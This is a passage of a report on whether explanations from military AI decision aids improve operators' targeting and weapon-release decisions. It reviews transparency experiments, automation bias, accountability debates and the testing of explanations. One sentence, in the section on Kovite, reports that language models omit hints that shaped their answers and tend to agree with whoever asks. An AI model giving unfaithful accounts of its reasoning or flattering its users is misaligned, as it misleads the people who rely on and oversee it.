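An explanation can be faithful, current and easy to read without improving anyone's decisions. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people a machine that is sometimes wrong, vary what its display shows, and count how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. They need both counts because a display can make people accept more advice whether it is right or wrong. Most participants in this research are students, and very few experiments involve a decision to use force.

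### Managing several uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to send a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on 24 missions. For each, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. Every participant used three displays. The simplest showed only the plan, another added reasons such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the fullest also stated what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

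Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used a similar task with 131 Australian undergraduates. Each student completed 200 missions and had up to 25 seconds in each to choose between the plans. The agent's advice was right 75% of the time. The simpler display showed how the agent weighed time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller one added the agent's calculations, the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain, and their expected effect on each plan.

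The table combines these results with the figures for Mercado's experiment from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency.

| Experiment | Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Mercado and colleagues | Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
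| Mercado and colleagues | Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Simpler | 86% | 72% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Fuller | 91% | 73% |

Mercado's participants got much better at rejecting wrong advice, but the Australian students did not. Over 100 missions, 25 of them with wrong advice, the students accepted about 7 wrong plans with either display (25 × 0.28 and 25 × 0.27). They rejected fewer correct plans, about 7 instead of 10 or 11. If a targeting cell behaved the same way, it would approve more correct recommendations and almost as many wrong ones as before.

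The displays probably explain much of this difference. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and the fullest display showed specific points of doubt. The Australian display reproduced the agent's mistakes. If the agent had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, and the student had to compare the chart with the map to notice. People are not good at noticing that something is absent, especially when the rest of the chart looks complete.

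Other experiments with this kind of task have also had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that they found the same shift towards agreeing with the agent in two earlier studies. They also report that a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice in a 2021 study by Bhaskara and others. In a 2023 study by Gegoff and others, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the agent was. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable agent but not from the more reliable one, perhaps because they saw less need to study the more reliable agent's reasons.

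Stowers and colleagues added predictions of each plan's success to the display, and then statements of uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted correct advice most often with the fullest display, but the 2016 account of the experiment did not report whether the differences were statistically significant. Tatasciore and colleagues count a fuller 2020 account among the studies in which transparency made people's use of advice more accurate.

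### When a date did not help

One of the clearest lessons of the Minab strike is that operators need to see how old information is, but an experiment by Wright and colleagues suggests that a date alone may not be enough. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent recommended changes of route. Bhaskara describes three versions of the agent's messages. The shortest recommended a change, a longer one added the reason ("Dense Fog"), and the longest also gave the age of the report ("1 [h]").

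Participants accepted wrong recommendations significantly less often when they saw the reason than when they saw only the recommendation. When they also saw the report's age, most of this benefit disappeared, and the remaining difference was not significant. Wright and colleagues thought the extra information had created ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and the display didn't help participants judge whether it was.

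This is a serious warning for designers, but it does not justify hiding dates. An age of one hour is hard to interpret, but an analyst could readily see why a nine-year-old entry for a building needs checking. A flag for conflicting sources, like those added to Maven after Minab, might also be easier to act on than a date alone.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting people choose how much detail to see did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Designers might offer operators this choice in the hope of avoiding overload.

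### The wider evidence on transparency

A 2022 systematic review, part of van de Merwe's dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, covers 17 experiments in which people responded to a machine's proposals, supervised it, or only monitored it. Transparency tended to help. The results were promising for both situation awareness and performance when people responded to proposals or supervised the machine, with no added mental workload. But the effects varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display.

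Responding to proposals resembles approving attacks one at a time, and supervising a machine resembles monitoring an air-defence system that the operator can stop. None of the three kinds of task studied resembles that of a commander who sets limits and then releases a weapon to operate for hours. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about how to explain a weapon to someone who has to predict its behaviour before releasing it.

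Designers expect transparency displays to improve operators' decisions by improving their mental models and situation awareness. Bhaskara also found that, of the five studies in the 2017 review, only one measured situation awareness and none directly tested whether participants had formed a more accurate mental model. In the study that measured awareness, Selkowitz and colleagues had participants monitor a robot travelling with an infantry squad. Adding the robot's predictions to the display helped participants understand its reasoning and anticipate what would happen next. When the display also included uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays.

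### Response time, workload and trust

Giving operators more information slowed them down in some experiments but not in others. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload, although they note that earlier research had found both. Response times did not change in Wright's convoy experiment either. In a different route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information.

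The Australian students were faster with the fuller display, taking 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 11.7. They also rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.2 on a ten-point scale instead of 4.5. The display adjusted each vehicle's scores for the weather and other conditions, so the students did not have to. This saves time, but a person who uses the machine's calculations without redoing them also accepts any errors in them.

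These findings are encouraging for designers who worry about overloading operators, but the participants had an easier job than most operators. The Australian students had no other tasks, and they learned after every mission whether they and the agent had been right. An analyst who approves a strike may never learn whether the target was correctly identified. In 2017, Bhaskara called for experiments on whether time pressure or extra work weakens the effects of transparency.

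The experiments found no consistent effect on trust. Mercado's participants trusted the agent's recommendations more when the display included uncertainty, while participants in Selkowitz's study trusted the robot more when they saw its predictions but not when uncertainty was added. Wright's convoy experiment found no clear overall change. In the Australian study, average trust rose from 2.4 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, even though the agent was wrong a quarter of the time with both displays.

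Several of these displays follow the SAT model of Chen and colleagues, which is meant to build justified trust rather than just more trust. A supplier that advertises higher trust ratings has therefore not shown that operators make better decisions.

### Showing how confident the machine is

About half of the students in the Australian study also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. Overall, these students did no better than those who saw no confidence rating.

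Participants paid attention to the agent's confidence rating. When the agent was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. The rating made them more willing to agree in some missions and less willing in others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The fuller display did not protect them from wrong advice that the agent gave with high confidence.

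An older study by McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots using an aid that advised them about ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice if they saw the aid's current confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point out why the results may differ. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would usually be right. Some pilots reported doing this. The students' agent was still right 60% of the time when it was less confident, so doing the opposite of its advice would have made the students' decisions worse.

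Whether a confidence rating helps depends on how clearly it distinguishes good advice from bad. A rating that drops only from 90% to 60% gives the operator a reason to look more carefully but does not show where the mistake is.

### Aids that identify soldiers and vehicles

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies that used a task closer to military targeting. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and reported whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one.

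Explaining to participants why an automated aid might make mistakes restored some of their trust in it, and they relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. This matters for weapons because designers often assume that telling operators about a limitation will make them more careful.

An honest reason could have this effect because it makes a strange error understandable. For example, an operator might learn that shadows sometimes cause a detector to make mistakes. But the same reason could be true of a detector that is wrong once in 100 images and one that is wrong 40 times in 100. The operator can't learn from it how often this detector is wrong, or whether a shadow has caused an error in the present image.

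Telling operators how often an aid is wrong seems to work better. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people play soldiers in a simulation. The participants had an aid that queried a target's transponder. If it got no answer, it reported "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose equipment had failed. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others.

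A later study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), *Beyond Identity*, put the reliability information on the screen. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the display showed the two separately. This is useful to designers because an operator looking at a target may not look at a figure in the corner of the screen.

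These simulations resemble weapon use more closely than the vehicle-planning tasks do, since participants had to decide whether to shoot. But the simulations tested a simple aid with known reliability, and operators in a war rarely have an exact reliability figure.

### Decisions about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine can change a person's decision about lethal force. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, decided which it had shown, heard a robot agree or disagree, and chose whether to fire a missile.

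The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, although the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. Making the robot more humanlike had a modest effect in one experiment, and its physical presence had no effect in the other.

Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were unsure of what they had seen and could not look at the marked image again, so a second opinion seemed valuable, and they could not tell that it was worthless. An analyst with recorded video is in a better position if there is time to replay it. The experiment shows that a machine can change people's decisions to kill without giving any real evidence. It did not compare different explanations, so it cannot show whether a better one would have helped.

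*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' choices were also affected by the difficulty of the task, their confidence and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

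A short briefing might therefore give operators just enough knowledge to trust a system too much. The study does not prove this, since it compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. Its participants were also members of the public who had not trained to identify aircraft and faced no consequences for a mistake.

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues studied a small group of health-care workers who made decisions about simulated patients when there were too few resources to treat everyone properly. They worked with a software agent under three arrangements that gave it different amounts of independence, and the agent could explain its reasoning in all three.

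The professionals hardly used the explanations during the task, which Van der Waa and colleagues suggest may be due to time pressure or too much trust in the agent. Afterwards, the professionals said they found the explanations useful. Participants felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later.

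Deciding whom to treat is morally different from deciding whom to attack, and the group was too small for firm conclusions about accuracy. Even so, the participants' working conditions were closer to those of a targeting cell than were those of a student choosing between two vehicles without time pressure. These participants would have told a designer that they wanted explanations, but their answer would have been a poor guide to whether they would read them.

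### Novices, experts and serving personnel

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, examined whether experience changes how useful an explanation is. They compared three displays of a robot teammate's decisions in Minecraft, a video game about collecting materials and building things. One gave no explanation, another gave a short phrase about the robot's current choice, and the third showed the whole decision tree with the active branches highlighted.

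In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's choices, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next. Neither explanation improved the participants' perception of the scene, probably because they could already see it from both the player's and the robot's point of view.

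In the second study, 30 people aged 18 to 23 worked with the robot to build a house as quickly as possible. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with either of the other displays. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longest when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing.

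The decision tree gave people the best understanding in the quiz but did not make them faster at the task. Participants still liked it, and rated the robot that used it as more intelligent than the one that gave no explanation. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it mostly distracted them.

Experienced officers may still need explanations. The researchers had designed the robot to be helpful, and they measured speed, not how many mistakes people caught. An expert may not need a reason for every normal decision but may badly need a warning when the machine behaves unusually. The experienced officers who tested the US Navy's TADMUS displays, for example, benefited from them.

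Studies of other professionals also suggest that transparency can help experts. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The dissertation containing this research reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this research, along with studies of nuclear plant control and automated driving, as evidence that experts generally benefit from transparency in more realistic tasks.

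No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether an explanation helps serving personnel reject a mistaken recommendation to attack. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, examines how transparency and the handover of control affect workload, situation awareness and trust, but it is about flying, not weapons. The Air Force's DASH trials in 2025 and 2026 involved serving battle managers, but they compared people with and without AI tools rather than the same tool with and without explanations.

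### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ most usefully in whether the explanation helped people check the answer. Mercado's fullest display showed which conditions the agent treated as uncertain, and participants had separate messages with relevant intelligence. The Australian students could also check the agent's work, but they had to find the error by comparing two parts of a busy screen. Holbrook's participants had no way to check the answer.

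*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer sufficiently easier than solving the maze alone. The researchers argue that some earlier studies may have found no benefit because reading the explanation took almost as much effort as doing the task.

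An operator may be able to read a heat map over a truck quickly, but it does little to show that the truck is a launcher. A link to yesterday's image of the same truck unloading furniture could let the operator rule that out in seconds. The maze experiments support this reasoning, although a maze has one correct route that anyone can trace, while evidence about a target is often incomplete.

The machine's accuracy also affects whether an explanation appears to work. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. If an explanation raises acceptance of all advice by five percentage points, people accept more correct advice but also more wrong advice, so the net effect depends on how often the machine is right.

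| Correct recommendations out of 100 | Extra correct ones accepted | Extra wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The same explanation and the same human behaviour would appear to improve decisions in an experiment with the most accurate machine, but to harm them in one with the least accurate. The bottom row matches the earlier example of a road with few military vehicles, where only 28% of the system's flags were right. An explanation could therefore improve decisions in a supplier's test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, yet be dangerous on a real road.

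People also adapt to how reliable a machine has been, as Gegoff's results and the automation conundrum suggest. A system that is right 99% of the time may produce too few errors for researchers to study. Researchers can make an experiment practical by raising the error rate, but this also changes how people behave, so results from advice that is wrong a quarter of the time may not hold for a much more reliable weapon.

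Time pressure can make an explanation more useful or less useful. A short explanation may save an operator from having to work out the reason, as it did for Paleja's novices, but busy people may ignore a longer one, as van der Waa's health-care workers did. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that decision aids can reduce how much an operator evaluates a problem independently. This may be worthwhile if the operator uses the time saved to check another source. If a commander uses it to demand more approvals per hour, the explanation could make decisions faster without making them safer.

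## When an explanation is the wrong remedy

Explanations help operators mainly by making a machine's answer easier to check. When operators have no time to check it, or nothing to check it against, an armed force can restrict what the machine does or give the operator a different job.

### Wood's case against explanations in combat

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations are most valuable to the engineers who design and repair military AI, and much less valuable to the people who use it in combat. Some of his premises are stronger than others.

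He starts from the fact that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Users of an anti-radiation missile, for example, need to know when it will go wrong, not why. This is mostly right, but people can misjudge simple rules too. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado relied on human-written criteria and apparently did not know how broad those criteria were. A short explanation of them would have helped, though in training rather than in the minute before firing.

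Wood then points out that nobody reads an explanation while an unsupervised weapon is attacking. He doubts that explanations prepared before launch would help much either. The weapon could meet so many situations that a complete set of explanations would be too long to use, and a short one would be unrepresentative. That is a good argument against giving a commander explanations of individual decisions. But testers can still use explanations such as heat maps to find general weaknesses, like a network's reliance on the ground around a vehicle. The commander then needs only the resulting rule, such as "use only in open desert".

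If an operator can stop the weapon, Wood sees risks in both short and long explanations. A short one may omit whatever caused the error, while a long one takes too much time and may require training in computer science. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, where a network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much the same on one photograph of a dog. Wood accepts that designers may solve this problem, and experiments suggest that they sometimes can. Mercado's participants rejected more wrong plans when the display named specific doubts, although a fuller display barely helped the Australian students do the same. An armed force therefore has to test each display rather than assume that explanations never work.

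Wood also worries that good explanations could make a system look easier to use than it is. Commanders might assume that anyone can operate it, or that training on one system is enough for another, and officials might treat explainability as a formality. He gives no example of this happening. The worry is still plausible, because people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment.

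Wood would rather rely on long practice with one machine, which he compares to handling a dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that might be there and for food that Buddy knows is there. A stranger with a written guide would do badly, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than a handler does but be worse at predicting what the handler's own dog will do.

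The comparison suits a crew that trains with one weapon for months, but it fits targeting software badly. Buddy's owner soon finds out whether there was food, while an analyst may get no such feedback. A supplier can also replace the software's model overnight, and experience with the old one may then mislead the analyst. Wood also writes that the reason for the sniffing affects what he has to do about it, so he agrees that reasons matter and claims only that people learn them better from experience than from descriptions. That may be true of dogs, but somebody would have to test it for software.

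Wood's last example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655. He blames poor teamwork between people and machines, not opaque software, and the official inquiry largely supports him. But an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have helped the captain without explaining how Aegis worked. Wood's argument applies to explanations of a machine's reasoning, so it does not weaken the case for showing operators how their data has changed, how old it is and where it came from.

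### Human reasoning is opaque too

*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes experiments in which people sincerely gave the wrong reasons for their own choices. Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and a US Army reserve lawyer, disputes the assumption, common among people who demand explanations from machines, that a human decision-maker could give one.

In one experiment, participants memorised pairs of words and then named a laundry detergent. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" named Tide about twice as often as the others, but nobody gave the words as a reason. They said, for example, that they liked the box or that their mother used it. In another experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 25% of these swaps, and when they didn't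 notice, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite sees similar failures of reasoning in two American attacks in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men building a fighting position. In 2015, a member of an aircrew asked whether people outside a building in Kunduz might be civilians. The person directing the crew from the ground replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the people there were hostile. The building was a hospital, and the attack killed about 40 civilians. Kovite concludes that if researchers succeed in building AI that can explain itself, it may be easier to correct than people.

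She is right that machines have an advantage here, because engineers can rerun a recorded case with one input changed, which nobody can do with a soldier. But she also expected well-made explainable AI to avoid the faults of human explanations. Language models have since shown the same fault, often leaving out hints that influenced their answers. A chatbot might not have given the Kunduz crew a better answer, since these models tend to agree with the person asking.

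Defenders of human judgement can reply that investigators can question people, instructors can train them, and courts can punish them. Questioning is a limited advantage, because witnesses can be sincerely wrong, as the crew of the USS Vincennes were. Training does not clearly favour people either, because engineers can retrain a model and update every copy, although this would spread any new fault just as widely.

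Kovite's evidence undermines the idea that machines must explain themselves because people can, but it does not show that a machine could take over a person's responsibility. The prospect of punishment by a court gives an officer, but not software, a reason to check before approving an attack.

### Who takes the blame

Puscas warns that if an AI system were fully transparent and explainable, the blame for any error might fall entirely on the operator, because no mechanism exists for holding AI accountable. She thinks operators could then bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility.

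Suppose a commander orders an analyst to review 30 targets an hour, or one every two minutes, but reading the software's explanation for each one properly takes six. The analyst approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a clinic. The third page of the explanation mentioned a map that marked the building as a clinic. Investigators can truthfully say that the analyst had the information, even though the commander's order didn't leave enough time to read it.

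The worry is justified, but withholding explanations would be a poor response. Without them, the analyst would be less likely to avoid the error, and investigators would find it harder to show that the database or the supplier was at fault. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports the view of Jovana Davidovic, a University of Iowa professor who studies military ethics, that developers share the responsibility. To divide the blame fairly, investigators need a record of how long the analyst had, how many targets were waiting, who set the pace, and what the screen showed without scrolling. Analysts also need permission to postpone a target for lack of time without being penalised.

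### What witnesses told Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

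In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Oliverio reported witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Two of the organisations had already published their concerns in June. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) described how armed forces were bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including choosing targets and weighing civilian harm. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

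In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI systems, doubts that people who double-check an AI system's work can catch every mistake.

These warnings matter for any law that relies on human involvement. In July, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced a bill to ensure that people are "meaningfully involved" before AI-enabled weapons use lethal force. If a click counted as meaningful involvement, an operator could comply in a second. Requiring an explanation would not solve this, because the operator also needs time to read it. A rule could instead set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per reviewer, and an inspector could check either from the logs.

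### Limits on target type, area and duration

Limits can reduce the harm from a machine's errors even if nobody understands why it makes them. Suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, and four civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour. If the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a target, the average number of mistakes per mission is

(10 × 4 × 0.5) ÷ 200 = 0.1,

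or one in every ten missions. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to 0.025, or one in every 40 missions.

A limit on target type works only if the targets have a detectable feature that civilians rarely share. Military radar signals often qualify, but the shape of a truck doesn't. To limit the area, a commander needs recent information about who is there, and the weapon must be able to determine its position even if the enemy jams its navigation. A limit on duration must expire before the commander's information is out of date. In Tan's example, 20 minutes was long enough for a tank formation to scatter. All of these limits also exclude some lawful targets.

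The error rate of one in 200 holds only in conditions like those in the tests. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, warns that trained systems are not reliably predictable outside such conditions. It notes that some proposals would nevertheless extend autonomous targeting from constrained air defence to ground operations and cities. If the error rate in a city were one in 20, even the smaller and shorter mission would produce 0.25 mistakes on average, more than the original mission did.

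A decision-support system needs other limits, because it does not patrol an area. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that such systems and autonomous weapons both affect people's role in targeting decisions but differ in scope of use. An armed force could stop its software from proposing as a target any building whose database entry nobody has verified in the past year. If the school in Minab was proposed from its old entry, as press reports suggest, this rule would have excluded it without anyone having to notice the entry's date.

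### Orders set in advance

Many diplomats and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) argues that this phrase assumes machines with little autonomy and leads people to micromanage more capable ones. The paper suggests that officers should command machines more as they command people.

Their model is mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The commander also assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress.

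A lieutenant ordered to keep an enemy convoy from crossing a bridge would probably hold fire if refugees were on it, even if the orders did not mention refugees. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to foresee the situation, or tests have to show that the weapon will recognise it. Before launch, the commander could have the system list the conditions in which it would attack, wait or abort, and compare them with the orders. This list is also an explanation, but the commander may have an hour to read it instead of a few seconds.

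Hepworth and colleagues assess how far machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "yes and no". They illustrate the proposal with a vignette, which is not evidence that it would work. Trust is particularly difficult because officers trust subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and are accountable for their actions. Orders set in advance also fit badly with the legal duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage if the number of civilians present could change after launch.

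### Evidence for and against the operator's own ideas

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision aids should often give no recommendation. He compares an imaginary friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, with another called Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

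Most explainable AI, like Bluster, justifies the machine's choice, and usually does so even when answering "why not the alternative?" In Miller's approach, evaluative AI, the software may narrow down the possibilities, but the person decides which to examine. His prototype for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three. If a doctor selects one form of skin cancer, the prototype lists the signs that support that diagnosis, such as bleeding, and the signs against it, such as itching.

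An analyst could examine a building in the same way. After the analyst proposes that it is a military depot, the software might show an old database entry that supports this and a recent map that contradicts it by marking the building as a clinic. The analyst could then propose "clinic" and see the evidence for and against that. The US Navy's TADMUS panel worked similarly, although it started with an assessment that the officer could change.

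Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, which supports the emphasis on contrary evidence. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it.

In related research, making people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's recommendation slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked it least. Miller's method probably takes more mental effort than accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and he acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore.

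If targeting software starts by giving the analyst a list of 300 buildings to examine, each building's place on the list is already a recommendation. If the software also rules out "clinic" as a building's possible use, the analyst may never consider it. The software would have to show possible uses that would make an attack unlawful alongside those that would make it lawful, and draw on sources likely to contain evidence of civilian use.

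### Choosing a remedy

| Choice | Stronger when | Weaker when |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommendation | Operators have time to check it against a source the machine did not use | They must act in seconds, or the explanation only repeats the machine's data |
| Limit target type, area and duration | Errors are concentrated in conditions that people can recognise beforehand | Nobody has tested the machine in similar conditions |
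| Set orders in advance | Communications may fail, the situation changes slowly, and tests show how the machine carries out such orders | The attack's lawfulness depends on facts that may change after launch |
| Show evidence for and against the operator's ideas | Experienced staff make a few important decisions and have time to explore | They face hundreds of targets a day or an incoming missile |

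A designer with test results can compare some of these choices. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. Twenty of the 100 concern towns, and seven of those 20 are wrong. With an explanation on the screen, operators reject four of the 10 wrong recommendations and three correct ones. A rule against using the system in towns would block seven wrong recommendations and 13 correct ones.

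If acting on a wrong recommendation could destroy an occupied house and a correct one can wait for a person to confirm it, the rule is clearly better. If the system warns of missiles approaching a crowded base, losing 13 correct warnings could lead to more deaths than the rule prevents. The two remedies can also work together, because operators who no longer receive recommendations about towns have more time to check the other 80, three of which are still wrong.

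When operators cannot check the recommendations and testers cannot establish where the system is reliable, none of these remedies is adequate, and the commander should not use the system for that task.

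## Testing an explanation and training operators to use it

An armed force can test an explanation in four steps, checking whether it is faithful to the model, whether operators understand it, whether it improves their decisions, and whether it still does so under a realistic workload and attempts at deception. The order matters because a failure at one step makes later results hard to interpret. If the explanation is unfaithful, for example, operators who understand it have learned something false about the weapon.

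### Is the explanation faithful?

Testers can combine the checks that researchers use on heat maps and language models into one procedure.

1. They take the exact version of the model that operators will use. Engineers sometimes compress a model to fit a weapon's computer, and the compressed copy may behave differently.
2. They replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and check that the explanations change.
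3. They plant a cause, such as an outdated database entry that lists a building as military, and run each case with and without it. If the entry changes the answer, the explanation should mention it.
4. They also examine cases in which the entry changes neither the answer nor the system's confidence. The explanation should not give the entry as a reason in these cases.

The last step catches explanations that list every input. Suppose the planted entry changes the answer in 200 cases and has no effect in another 100. Such an explanation would mention the entry in all 300 cases and get a perfect score on the first 200, but it would not help anyone find the real cause. An explanation that mentions the entry in 160 of the 200 cases and 10 of the 100 is much more informative, although it still misses the entry in 40 cases where it changed the answer.

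This procedure can test only the causes that someone thinks to plant. An explanation that fails the test may still point to useful evidence, but the screen should not present it as the machine's reason.

### Does the operator understand it?

The best-known test of an operator's understanding is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Operators work in a simulator until it freezes without warning and the screens go blank. They then answer questions from memory, and testers compare the answers with the simulator's record. Testers time the freezes at random, but usually wait at least three minutes before the first one so that operators can form a picture of the situation.

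*Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000) lists 16 questions for air traffic controllers. The table gives one for each level of situation awareness, followed by invented questions for an officer whose air-defence system has labelled an aircraft hostile.

| Level | For an air traffic controller | For the officer, about the aircraft | For the officer, about the machine |
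|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is this aircraft's altitude? | Is the aircraft climbing, level or descending? | Which mode is the system in? |
| Comprehension | Which aircraft are following the advice they received? | Which evidence suggests that it is an airliner? | Why did the system prefer "hostile" to "airliner"? |
| Projection | Which pairs of aircraft will come too close if they stay on course? | Where will it be in one minute? | What will the system do if the aircraft turns away? |

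The questions have to cover the whole job. If they were all about the explanation, officers would soon learn to study it and neglect the radar, and their scores would rise only because they had shifted their attention.

In their Minecraft experiment, Paleja and colleagues asked people what the robot would do next, what it would do if conditions changed, and what would make it do something they wanted. Questions like these show whether people have a usable mental model.

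SAGAT can also show which part of an operator's understanding has improved. Endsley and colleagues tested ten controllers with a display of the manoeuvres that pilots intended to make. The controllers became much better at knowing which aircraft were following their advice, but their mental workload rose. The controllers found the freezes moderately intrusive. Earlier studies in aircraft simulators found no sign that freezes affected performance, but one of them involved only six pilots, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Testers can avoid any such effect by measuring decisions in separate sessions without freezes, as Paleja and colleagues did.

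Military testers often use weaker methods. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes current practice as "inconsistent and rarely objective". SART, a popular questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness, predicts mission performance only weakly, and critics argue that it mostly measures workload. Self-ratings would also miss the error on the USS Vincennes, because crew members who wrongly believed that the airliner was descending might have rated their awareness highly.

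### Does it improve decisions?

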